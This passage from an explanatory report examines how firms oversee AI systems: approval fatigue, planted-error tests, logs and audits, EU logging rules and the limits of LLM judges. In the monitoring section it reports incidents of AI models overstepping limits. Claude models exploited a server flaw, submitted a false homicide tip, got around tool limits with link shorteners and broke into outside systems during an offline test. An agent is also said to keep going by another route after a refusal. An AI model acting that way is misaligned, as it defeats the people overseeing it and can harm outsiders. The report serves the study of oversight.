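Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. Each refusal can therefore lead to one more request to check, which gives a busy approver a further reason to approve.

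### Is approving almost everything a mistake?

A 97 percent approval rate could be right, since most of a coding agent's requests are probably to do harmless things, such as list files or run tests. If one in a thousand requests were dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9 percent. Users also seem to pay attention when a decision matters. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before starting work, and users reject 39 percent of those plans.

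Careful checking may also take more time than it is worth. If reading a request takes ten seconds, a developer spends nearly three hours reading a thousand requests for each dangerous command she sees. At the testers' catch rate, she would spend about 20 hours for each one she stopped. That time is well spent if the worst outcome is a deleted customer database, but not if it is a lost scratch file. Bartolucci and Vivo's conscientious reviewer skips low-risk drafts for much the same reason.

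This argument justifies the approval rate, but it doesn't show that the approvers are checking requests. Someone who approves harmless requests because they are harmless should stop at a dangerous one, and 86 percent of the testers did not. The approval rate can't distinguish people who check from people who don't. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a person who reads everything approves 99.9 percent and a person who reads nothing approves 100 percent.

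*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1 percent of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the second. Their comments per review fell by 22 percent between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

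Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust, but their data fit both explanations. They argue that reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting as thoroughly, but a reviewer with good reason to expect fewer faults also has good reason to inspect less thoroughly. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the code improved.

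The same doubt applies to any firm that uses past approvals to decide what an agent may do without asking. *Let the Agent Do It* warns that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A rule based on such approvals would give the agent standing permission to do things that the approvers had not considered carefully.

### Separating sound approval from empty approval

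Planting errors is the most direct test because it shows what approvers do with a bad output. The insurer could add 100 claims with a wrong suggested payment to the adjusters' queue over three months and set the payment system to hold payment on them. Each adjuster would see two or three, too few to judge anyone individually. If the department caught 60, its true catch rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. Checking the planted claims would take about five hours, compared with 1,250 for the real ones.

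The planted errors have to resemble those the assistant makes, since absurd ones would inflate the score. Adjusters should know that the firm plants errors, but not which errors are planted. Some will check more carefully as a result, which is a benefit as long as the test continues.

Time per decision is easier to measure, but only very short times are strong evidence of poor review, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A long time may mean only that the file was waiting. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from a change's submission to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours while comments fell, probably because changes sat in a queue. Short times can also mislead when the work happens elsewhere, as with the ethics board members who read proposals before a three-minute discussion. The insurer should time how long each file is open and count the approvals for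 which nobody opened the file.

An overrule rate means little without a comparison. Adjusters who change 2 percent of the suggested payments may be checking a good assistant carefully or missing a bad one's errors. If a vendor update makes the assistant worse in the validators' tests and the rate stays at 2 percent, the adjusters probably aren't reading the suggestions they approve. The insurer can also assign claims at random and compare adjusters. One who never overrules the assistant, when others with the same mix of claims overrule one suggestion in twenty, deserves a closer look. Setting a target rate would make the measure unreliable, because adjusters could meet it by overruling at random.

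A firm can learn how much harm the errors cause by checking the outcomes of approved cases. Waiting for complaints does not work well. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. One patient who did, a doctor, got his $350 blood test paid for only after an outside reviewer overturned the denial, seven months after the test. A low number of successful appeals would therefore be a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

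Reviewing a random sample would reveal much more. A doctor who spent four minutes on each of 200 denials, with the patient's file open, would need about 13 hours, compared with 20,000 hours to review every denial. That sample would be large enough to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 10%.

Firms should also be cautious when comparing outcomes between groups. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the automated check. An AI model did the grading. Users had also chosen their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work, a doubt that assigning the mode at random would remove.

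## Records and internal audit

A firm can re-examine a past AI decision only if it kept a record of that decision. For its claims assistant, the insurer needs a file describing what the firm approved and a log of what the assistant did on each claim.

The file should cover five things:

- **Purpose:** the approved use and who may rely on it.
- **Data:** what the assistant reads and which companies receive that information.
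- **Tests:** the results, with the version tested and the sample of past claims.
- **Limits:** here, no injury claims and no suggested payment above $5,000.
- **Changes:** what someone altered, when, and who agreed to it.

A log entry should contain the time, the documents the assistant read, its output and what the adjuster did with it. It should also identify the versions of the model and the prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with every claim). At 400 claims a day over 250 working days, the log gains 100,000 entries a year.

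### One file through three changes

Suppose the file is correct when the insurer approves the assistant in January. In March a claims manager spends two minutes editing the prompt so that the assistant also writes a sentence explaining the payment, and adjusters start pasting that sentence into letters to customers. But the insurer approved the assistant for internal summaries, and the validators never tested its explanations.

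In June a vendor release lets the assistant read repairers' invoices. The file does not list invoices among the data and has the wrong version number, and the validators' sample contained no claims with invoices. The vendor may have announced the change in one line of a release note that went to the IT department.

In September the vendor replaces the language model inside the product with one from another company. Customers' information now goes to a firm that isn't named in the file, and all the test results are for a model the insurer no longer uses. The $5,000 limit still officially applies. But if the vendor enforces it through the prompt rather than in the payment software, nobody knows whether the new model follows it as reliably as the old one did.

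| Part of the file, if nobody updates it | January | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Data | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Tests | Correct | Incomplete | Incomplete | For another model |
| Limits | Correct | Correct | Correct | Unverified |
| Changes | Correct | One missing | Two missing | Three missing |

The inventory still has one row for the assistant, and someone could have judged the first two changes too small to report. If a customer complains in October about a misleading explanation, the investigator will open a file that does not mention explanations. Unless the log includes the prompt version, she cannot easily tell which customers received letters written under the new instructions.

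Files go out of date quickly at this rate of change. Suppose changes arrive at random, three a year on average, and staff correct each file only at its re-review every two years. A file would stay fully correct for about four months on average, so at any time about five files in six would contain an error. With one change a year, 57 percent would. If re-reviews took place every four years, these shares would rise to 92 and 75 percent. Many of the errors would be trivial, such as an old version number, but staff would have to check the files to know which.

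Recording changes as they happen takes little time by comparison. At one hour per change, recording three changes a year for each of 200 systems would take 600 hours, a tenth of the five-person review team's annual capacity. The harder problem is that the people who know about a change, such as the claims manager and the vendor, usually don't maintain the file.

### Missing logs and unexplained incidents

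The benchmarking study found that a third of banks kept no logs for their generative AI models. It also found that few banks reviewed prompt logs systematically, and that the larger ones concentrated on higher-risk uses.

A bank may keep no log because records of customer conversations hold personal information that it must protect and might have to hand over in a lawsuit. Some banks without logs may also use generative AI only to draft internal notes. But without logs, a bank cannot sample past outputs or work out how many customers an error affected.

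Between February 6 and 22, 2026, ISACA surveyed 681 people in Europe who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. It found that 42 percent were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. Only 11 percent were completely confident. Their doubts deserve some weight because they would probably have to do the investigating, although the survey measured their confidence, not their organisations' ability.

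They knew even less about stopping a system. Fifty-nine percent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt one after a security incident, close to the 56 percent in ISACA's worldwide results. Another 21 percent said it would take half an hour or less. ISACA infers that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. This inference is too strong, because a privacy specialist may not know the shutdown time even when the operations team does. ISACA's chief global strategy officer also said that the gap between deployment and governance is growing, but a single round of answers cannot show change over time.

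A third of respondents said their organisation does not require employees to disclose when they have used AI in their work, so some uses may never be recorded. Twenty-six percent said people review AI decisions after the fact, which requires a record of those decisions. When asked who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm, 20 percent did not know and 38 percent named the board or an executive.

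The insurer could test its records instead of relying on confidence in them. It could pick ten claims from three months ago and ask two people who hadn't worked on them to establish which version of the AI system produced each suggestion, what information it used, and why the adjuster accepted it. If they failed on four of the ten, the insurer would learn more about its records than it could from a survey.

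### What internal auditors get to see

Internal auditors are supposed to find stale files and missing logs, but they do not check everything. The head of internal audit typically ranks the parts of the firm by risk and proposes a plan for the year, which the board or its audit committee approves. Auditors may review the riskiest areas every year or two and others every few years. In deciding what to include in the plan, the head of internal audit has to weigh AI systems against payroll, financial reporting and everything else.

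*Internal Audit Is Being Asked to Do More With Less* (2026), an announcement from the IIA's Internal Audit Foundation, reports that cybersecurity and IT together take about 20 percent of audit effort in most sectors. It gives no separate figure for AI. Suppose the insurer has ten auditors with 1,200 productive hours each a year, and 20 percent of that time, or 2,400 hours, goes to cybersecurity and IT. If AI gets a quarter of those hours and examining one system's file takes 30 hours, the auditors can examine 20 files a year.

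In the next table, the plan stays at 20 files while the number of systems grows. The table assumes that one system in ten is high-risk and that the auditors want to see each high-risk system every two years.

| Systems in use | Share of files examined in a year | High-risk systems | Files needed for the two-year cycle | Files left for all other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
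| 300 | 6.7% | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 400 | 5% | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 600 | 3.3% | 60 | 30 | None, and 10 short |

Examining 10 percent of 600 systems would take 1,800 hours, three-quarters of all the time the auditors have for cybersecurity and IT.

The falling percentage of files checked matters less if the aim is to judge whether staff keep files up to date. A random sample of 20 files gives about as good an estimate of the share that are out of date among 600 systems as among 200. If six of the 20 are out of date, the true share is probably between 12 and 54 percent in either firm. That range is wide, but it is enough for a board to conclude that staff are not keeping files up to date and to order a check of all of them.

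A fixed sample is much worse at finding particular bad systems. Suppose 1.5 percent of systems have a serious unreported fault, which means three systems in a firm with 200 and nine in a firm with 600. Checking twenty random files a year would find about one of them every three years in either firm, and the larger firm would have three times as many still running.

Choosing files by risk makes auditors more likely to check high-risk systems. But at 400 systems they open only high-risk files, so they can no longer discover that someone put a dangerous system in a low tier. Reserving five of the 20 files for a random draw from the lower tiers would restore that check. The auditors would then see each high-risk system about every two years and eight months instead of every two years, which seems worth accepting.

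Audit teams are not growing enough to support a larger plan. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of internal audit between October and December 2025. The share who called their funding mostly or completely sufficient fell from 53 to 45 percent in a year, and the share who called it insufficient rose from 22 to 30 percent. Eighteen percent of teams lost staff, up from 11 percent. The Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* compares the 18 percent figure with 19 percent in 2009.

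Still, more teams grew than shrank, with about 25 percent adding staff. Financial services did best, with 32 percent of teams growing and 10 percent shrinking, so the banks and insurers that face the most questions about AI may also have the best-staffed audit teams. But about 86 percent of audit heads also oversee at least one area outside internal audit, most often fraud investigation. Their teams cannot audit those areas independently.

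Audit teams may lack skills more than time. In Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026*, 28 percent of audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. The survey covered 213 leaders worldwide, according to the trade news site Auto Remarketing. AuditBoard, as Optro was formerly called, reported that 57 percent had kept full-time headcount flat while their duties expanded. Optro sells audit software and also sponsored the Internal Audit Foundation's survey, so it had a commercial interest in both surveys showing auditors under strain.

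Optro also found that 63 percent had not defined a governance framework for AI or a risk appetite, meaning how much risk the board will accept. Even a skilled auditor can then do less. She can report that a claims assistant has no test results after September, but unless a written rule requires them, she can't report a breach and can only give her opinion that the results should exist.

### How long a problem goes unnoticed

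The time between an event and its discovery shows whether anyone is reading the records. It is one of the few measures of oversight that a firm can calculate from dates, and Anthropic has published enough detail about its own failures to illustrate it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its Claude models exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

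Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not restrict submitting forms.

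The model sent the tip on July 18, 2026. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to the police account in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's report dates the notification October 8 and says it came as soon as the technical review was complete. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", but they had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

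Anthropic took longer to discover another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 during a cybersecurity test that should have had no internet access. The company discovered this in August, according to its *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, had found three similar incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included this one. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

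The record had existed for more than six months, so keeping logs does not by itself shorten the delay. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious. At one minute each, reading those 9.2 million would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for 128 people.

Anthropic's choices about what to check explain these delays at least as well as a staff shortage does. Its monitoring may not have been looking for form submissions, which its instructions had not ruled out, and more people running the same July scan would have missed the same transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, before the summer's incidents, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact,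 although it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time.

Anthropic describes a capacity shortage elsewhere in its work. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks its models learn from, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge every environment that the automated review flagged. In April, the company froze changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of those in use, and reinstated them only after repairs. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. This evidence does not link the shortage to the police tip.

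A firm that measures its own delays can learn more by separating one-off events from repeated faults. Suppose someone at the insurer reads 20 randomly chosen log entries a day and the assistant underpays one claim in 200. The reader will find the first underpayment after about ten working days, whether the assistant handles 400 claims a day or 800. By then the assistant will have underpaid about 20 customers at the lower volume and 40 at the higher. For a single event such as the false tip, doubling the volume cuts the reader's chance of ever seeing it from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

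Average delay can also mislead, because it includes only events that somebody eventually found. Anthropic's August discovery made its record of delays look worse, even though it came from a more thorough look at the transcripts. A firm should therefore record how it found each event, along with the dates of the event, its discovery and the first report to anyone affected. It could also plant a harmless breach of the rules on a known date and measure how long staff take to notice.

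### What EU law requires firms to keep

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes some of these records compulsory. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires a firm that uses such a system to monitor it and to keep its logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period. The developer is mainly responsible for writing and updating the technical file, and must keep it for ten years after putting the system on the market.

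Public bodies, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the AI's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. They must update the assessment when the facts in it change.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for those built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026). The amending law took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

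The six-month minimum would have been long enough to investigate the false tip. But a firm that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs left from an incident like the one in January by the time it searched in August. The duty also covers only logs under the firm's control, so a firm whose vendor hosts the system would need a contract that gives it access to the logs.

Many AI systems fall outside the rules. Hiring tools and credit scoring are on the Act's high-risk list, but claims handling in home and motor insurance is not. If the insurer operated in the EU, it would probably have to keep logs for a tool that ranks job applicants, but its own policy would determine whether it kept them for its claims assistant.

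## Ways to add review capacity

To avoid longer waits or thinner checks, a firm has to find more review hours or reduce the hours it needs. In year three of the worked example, the firm's rules call for 7,000 hours and its five reviewers have 6,000. The table shows how large each remedy would have to be to close that gap on its own, and how many hours short the firm would be in year four if the remedy stayed the same size.

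| Remedy | Term of the load formula it changes | Enough to close the gap in year three | Hours short in year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Governance capacity | One more reviewer, at five-sixths of full time | 1,000 |
| Shared designs | Hours per first review | 67 of the 100 new systems need 15 hours instead of 30 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers in business teams | Governance capacity | 57 trained employees give 25 hours a year each | 1,000 |
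| Shared or outside review | Hours per first review | 50 of the 100 new systems need 10 hours instead of 30 | 1,000 |
| Process redesign | Hours per first review | Clerks take over 10 of the 30 hours | 1,000 |
| Intake limit | New systems | 67 new systems instead of 100 | About 670 |
| AI-assisted review | Hours per first review | AI saves 13 hours per review, and people redo one review in ten | 1,000 |

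Most of these remedies would delay the shortage by only one year, because a one-time saving does not reduce the yearly checks on the next 100 systems. To get back to year one's 83 percent utilisation, the firm would need about twice as much of any remedy. Shared designs could not provide that much, because they would save only 1,500 hours even if all 100 new systems used one.

### More reviewers

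Two extra reviewers would bring the team back to 83 percent busy in year three, but the firm would need another one every year after that. It could write a staffing rule into the budget to avoid renegotiating headcount each year. A reviewer who is 83 percent busy does 1,000 hours of review a year, enough for the yearly checks on 100 systems or the first reviews of 33. A rule of one reviewer per 100 systems in use and three per 100 systems added therefore gives seven reviewers in year three and eight in year four.

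Banks seem to staff in roughly this way. RMA (2023), an association for bank risk managers, found a close match between a bank's size, the number of its models and the number of its model risk staff. Because this compares different banks, it does not show that a bank hires when its own list of models grows. Model risk staff at banks of every size also told ProSight that they were short of people.

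Tying the review budget to the inventory also gives managers a reason to keep the inventory short. If the claims department pays a fee for each deployment, its managers will be tempted to enter "claims" once instead of listing eight uses. The firm could fund reviews centrally, or have internal audit check the count against software invoices. Hiring also adds to the team's work at first. If each new hire takes up 200 hours of colleagues' time in the first year, two hires will take 400 hours from an overloaded team before they relieve it.

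### Designs that many deployments share

The insurer could approve a design once and let many departments use it. One design might cover assistants that read a single kind of file, write a summary for staff, and cannot send messages or make payments. A department that stays within those limits would need only a short check of its own data and purpose.

Sharma's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* recommends a small-scale version of this proposal, in which staff keep to a library of approved and validated prompts. McKinsey recommends a central AI platform with shared standards and built-in safeguards, and reports that 90 percent of banks have a central function for AI. The role of that function varies. In McKinsey's European survey, a central team developed all the AI use cases at 25 percent of banks and set priorities and supported other teams at 43 percent, while at 32 percent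 each business area worked by itself. Neither source measures how many review hours a shared design saves, so the 15 hours in the table is an assumption.

A fault in a shared design, or an update to it, affects every system that uses it. If 200 systems share a design and each needs the usual 5 hours of checking after a material change, one update requires 1,000 hours of checking, as much as the whole gap. The firm avoids this only if it tests the update centrally and accepts the result for most of the 200 systems.

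Departments will also use tools in ways the approved design doesn't cover. Staff may start pasting sentences from an assistant approved for internal summaries into letters, as they did at the insurer in March. Someone has to notice when a tool no longer fits the design.

### Trained reviewers inside business teams

Other firms could copy the groups of security champions at software firms, which earlier BSIMM studies called "satellites". According to Synopsys, 13 of the 15 highest-scoring firms in the eleventh edition of BSIMM had such a group, with an average of 269 people. Some firms place one or two champions in each product group, and the more successful champion groups meet regularly to compare notes.

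This shows that champions are common in firms with well-developed security programmes, but not that they improved those programmes. BSIMM scores a firm by the number of security practices its assessors find, and running a champions group is one of those practices. Firms that can spare 269 people probably also spend more on everything else.

In the worked example, 57 champions giving 25 hours each would supply 1,425 hours. The central team might spend five hours a year training each champion and then recheck a tenth of their work. That would take about 425 hours, leaving a net gain of about 1,000. The allowances for training and rechecking are guesses, but leaving them out would overstate the gain. If every department that adopts AI also supplies a champion, this capacity grows with use, while the capacity of a fixed central team does not.

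A champion in the claims department works for the manager who wants to keep using the assistant, so she is not independent and her check cannot replace validation by people outside the department. She is better placed to do tasks such as re-reviewing low-risk tools and reporting changes. The validators did not hear about the edited prompt in March, but she probably would have. Her time for this work is also at risk. If a storm doubles the claims, she is likely to drop AI checks first, and the lost review time will not appear in any governance budget.

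### Shared boards and outside reviewers

When many insurers buy the same claims assistant, their validators repeat one another's tests. Large medical trials created the same duplication. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (Christian, Goldberg and colleagues, 2002) estimated that the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) had about 160 late-stage trials under way, each at around 100 sites. Local ethics boards therefore did at least 16,000 first and annual reviews a year of the same 160 studies, plus about 20,000 reviews of amendments.

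In 2001 the National Cancer Institute started a central board of 16 experts to review each new late-stage trial for adults with cancer. The chair of a local board, or a small subcommittee, could read the central board's papers and accept its decision. The central board then took over the annual reviews, amendments and most reports of harm for that site, so the local board had less work each year as well as at the first review. The central board received only two or three new trials a month and could discuss each one at length.

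Local boards were slow to use the short route. By March 2002 they had used it 15 times and carried out a full review anyway 25 times. Christian and colleagues thought that worries about legal liability might be one reason, and warned that the central board would become just another layer of review if the pattern continued. These are early figures from a pilot with 22 institutions, reported by staff of the institutes that sponsored it. If the firm in the worked example used the short route at the same rate, only about 19 of its 50 eligible products would get the short review, and it would save fewer than 400 hours.

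A shared reviewer cannot test how each firm will use the product. It also replaces many separate judgements with one, so a fault it misses reaches every firm that relied on its review.

Independent ethics boards often charge the companies whose studies they review, and a board that rejects a study may lose that company's future business. In a GAO investigation, one of three independent boards approved a study of a fictitious device. This was a serious failure, but GAO did not send the same proposal to hospital boards, so the investigation doesn't show that payment was the cause. University boards face pressure too, because their employers depend on research grants.

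An AI vendor that pays for its own validation report creates the same conflict. Such reports are also scarce, as ProSight found. A group of insurers could jointly hire the reviewer, so that the vendor neither chooses nor pays it, and ask how many products the reviewer has failed. The reviewer would have a reason to rush under a fixed fee or work slowly under an hourly one, so the insurers would need to plant a few known faults to test its work.

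### Redesigning the process

One US university looked for the causes of delays at its two biomedical ethics boards before trying to fix them. Analysts examined 2,834 submissions that the boards approved in 2011 and 2012, excluding time the boards spent waiting for researchers. The type of review, the month of submission and the staff member in charge of the file all predicted how long approval took. Differences in training did not explain why some staff were slower. The analysts suspected workload but could not measure it reliably.

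From autumn 2013 the office changed its staffing and how it distributed files, increased training, told researchers how long to expect reviews to take, and monitored processing times more closely. When the analysts measured again after the changes had been in place for 15 months, processing times had generally improved and no longer differed from month to month. Expedited reviews took longer, however, which the analysts attributed to less experienced staff and a decision to review a wider range of studies that way.

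The office made its changes all at once and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which of them worked. Changes in staffing may explain part of the gain. The analysts, like those who studied the California campuses, measured the speed of review but not its quality.

Most of these changes shorten waits without reducing the hours of work. To reduce the hours, the firm has to take tasks away from its expert reviewers. If reviewers spend 10 of the 30 hours in a first review chasing vendors for missing documents, clerks could take over that task and free 1,000 reviewer hours. A clerk might, however, pass a file that is complete but unconvincing, and the reviewer, who no longer talks to the vendor early on, might not notice evasive answers.

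### Limits on intake

A firm can also require a review before any system runs and accept only as many systems as its reviewers can handle, which would be 67 in year three. Refusing a system saves 30 hours at once and 10 hours in every later year, so the limit both cuts the review load and slows its growth. If the firm never switched anything off, the limit would have to tighten each year. Retiring three systems frees enough hours for one first review, so retiring 100 of the 400 in use would close the same gap without turning away any new ones.

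Intake limits can work when the people who run the systems also decide what gets in. Anthropic, for example, froze changes to its training environments for about a month. The limits work less well when others can bypass them, as some investigators did even though federal rules backed the ethics boards.

The firm would therefore have to block unreviewed systems technically, for instance by refusing them access to claim files. It would also have to count urgent cases toward the limit of 67, because 30 exceptions on top would bring the total to 97. A limit is the only remedy that makes the business give something up openly, which is probably why managers like it least. They would lose less if the firm ranked proposals by expected benefit per hour of review instead of taking them in order of arrival.

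### What AI can do for a reviewer

A language model can do some of the paperwork in a validation. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) describes a "crew" of AI agents with one job each. One compares a model's documents with the organisation's modelling guide, step by step. Another retrains the model with the recorded settings and checks that the results match. The researchers verified every output by hand, so their experiment shows that agents can do these steps but doesn't show whether they save time.

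*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) summarises work on ethics review in which language models check whether a submission is complete, suggest a category of review, and compare the submission with the board's past decisions. Some of that work stresses that human oversight remains crucial.

A large language model (LLM) can also grade the outputs of the system under review. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. The insurer's validators might write a guide for scoring whether the summary gives the same repair cost as the estimate. The judge would receive the claim file, the assistant's summary and the guide, and return a score with a reason. It could grade all 400 claims a day, and the validators would read the ones with low scores.

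McKinsey says that automation can reduce validation time by 30 to 50 percent, and by more with AI, but does not explain how it made the estimate. If that range is right, automation would save 900 to 1,500 hours on year three's first reviews alone.

Much of such a saving may come from something other than AI. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that most comparisons credit an AI agent with gains from digital records and ordinary scripted tests. A fairer comparison is between those tests alone and the same tests plus an agent. The paper's example is an invented credit-scoring model with five planted faults, three of which scripted tests already report. A simulated assistant that repeats the test results scores three out of five and looks useful, although it finds nothing new.

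The paper also gives a break-even formula for the hours that an agent must save on each review:

*hours to save = (fixed cost ÷ number of reviews + other cost per review) ÷ cost of a staff hour*

With a fixed cost of $100,000, other costs of $100 a review and staff at $150 an hour, the agent must save 67 hours per review to break even if the firm does ten reviews, 14 if it does fifty, and about 7 for the 100 first reviews in the worked example. If AI shortened each of those 100 reviews by 13 hours and people redid ten in full to check it, the net saving would be 10 hours per review, worth $150,000 in total, and the tool would cost $110,000. A bank that validates a dozen models a year would struggle to break even. These prices are illustrative, and Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet tested a real agent.

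### Accuracy against expert reviewers

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to governance work and compares language models with legal experts. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, some of which broke the EU's AI Act. Three legal experts and ten language models scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for compliance with one article of the Act. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 excerpts. The worst, o3 mini, was far too lenient, scoring 54 percent of excerpts above the experts' median and 2 percent below it. When told to be harsh, GPT-4o became less lenient but matched the experts less well on every other measure.

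The experts' scores were an imperfect benchmark because the experts agreed only moderately with one another (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). For one credit-scoring excerpt, they gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The models also had an easier job than a validator does, because they judged only whether a document described a compliant system, and a real file can describe tests that nobody ran.

Newer models do about as well as experts on some matters of judgement. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores with one another's at 0.57. The exception was soundness, the quality nearest to what a validator assesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed with experts 66 to 96 percent of the time across 13 studies, with a median of 83 percent. In one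 of those studies, agreement fell from 83 to 51 percent when researchers compared the judge with the majority of experts instead of with any one expert.

Model judges agree with people less on subjective questions. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which used the same models and human raters throughout, agreement between models and people reached 88 percent of the human level on answer quality, but 58 and 66 percent on two more subjective scales. An insurer could therefore trust a model judge more on whether a summary matches the estimate than on whether a letter is fair to the customer.

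An AI reviewer can agree with people on most cases and still miss most of the faults. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models on a set of sentence pairs used to measure grammatical knowledge, about 5.5 percent of which were faulty. The models matched the human majority 94 to 95 percent of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9 to 20 percent of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47 percent. As with human approvers, overall agreement is a weak measure when most cases are sound, so a firm should test an AI reviewer by how many known faults it catches.

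Results on code support the same conclusion, though the models tested are no longer the best. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), none of the eight models found more than 31 percent of the problems that human reviewers had raised in 100 pull requests.

Some judges err in the opposite direction, by flagging too much. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), an automated judge labelled 41 percent of 194 AI answers dangerous, while human annotators labelled 13 percent dangerous. At the automated judge's rate, the insurer's judge would flag about 165 claims a day, and at least two-thirds of them would be false alarms. Clearing the false alarms at three minutes each would take more than five hours a day, or over 1,300 hours a year, more than the whole gap.

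### When the checker makes the same mistake

Using a second model to review the first helps only if the two fail on different cases. If the claims assistant mistakes a repair estimate's subtotal for the full price and the second model makes the same mistake, the second model will give the summary a high score and no one will check the summary.

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. When models acted as judges, they overrated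 models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Two numbers determine how often a pair of models accepts the same false claim: how often each is wrong (*p* and *q*) and how strongly their errors correlate (*ρ*). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

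*share of false claims both accept = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]*

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 4 percent of false claims will get past both. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. These correlations raise the share to 9.8 percent and 8.2 percent, so choosing a checker from another company helps a little. Halving both error rates helps much more, cutting the share to 4.2 percent even with a correlation of 0.36.

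Their measurements on 15 open-weight models fit this pattern. Pairing across families lowered the share from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models' internal signals, and raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. The models judged short factual claims, so the exact figures may not carry over to validation reports.

Adding more judges has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same skill would almost never have been wrong together.

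That experiment took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer on sentences that people often dispute, so some of the models' errors may be defensible. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge set-ups to check labels for online shopping. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), a jury of models did not help. Its rankings of clinical tools had almost no correlation with those of specialists, and one judge, GPT-5.5, clearly favoured its own answers.

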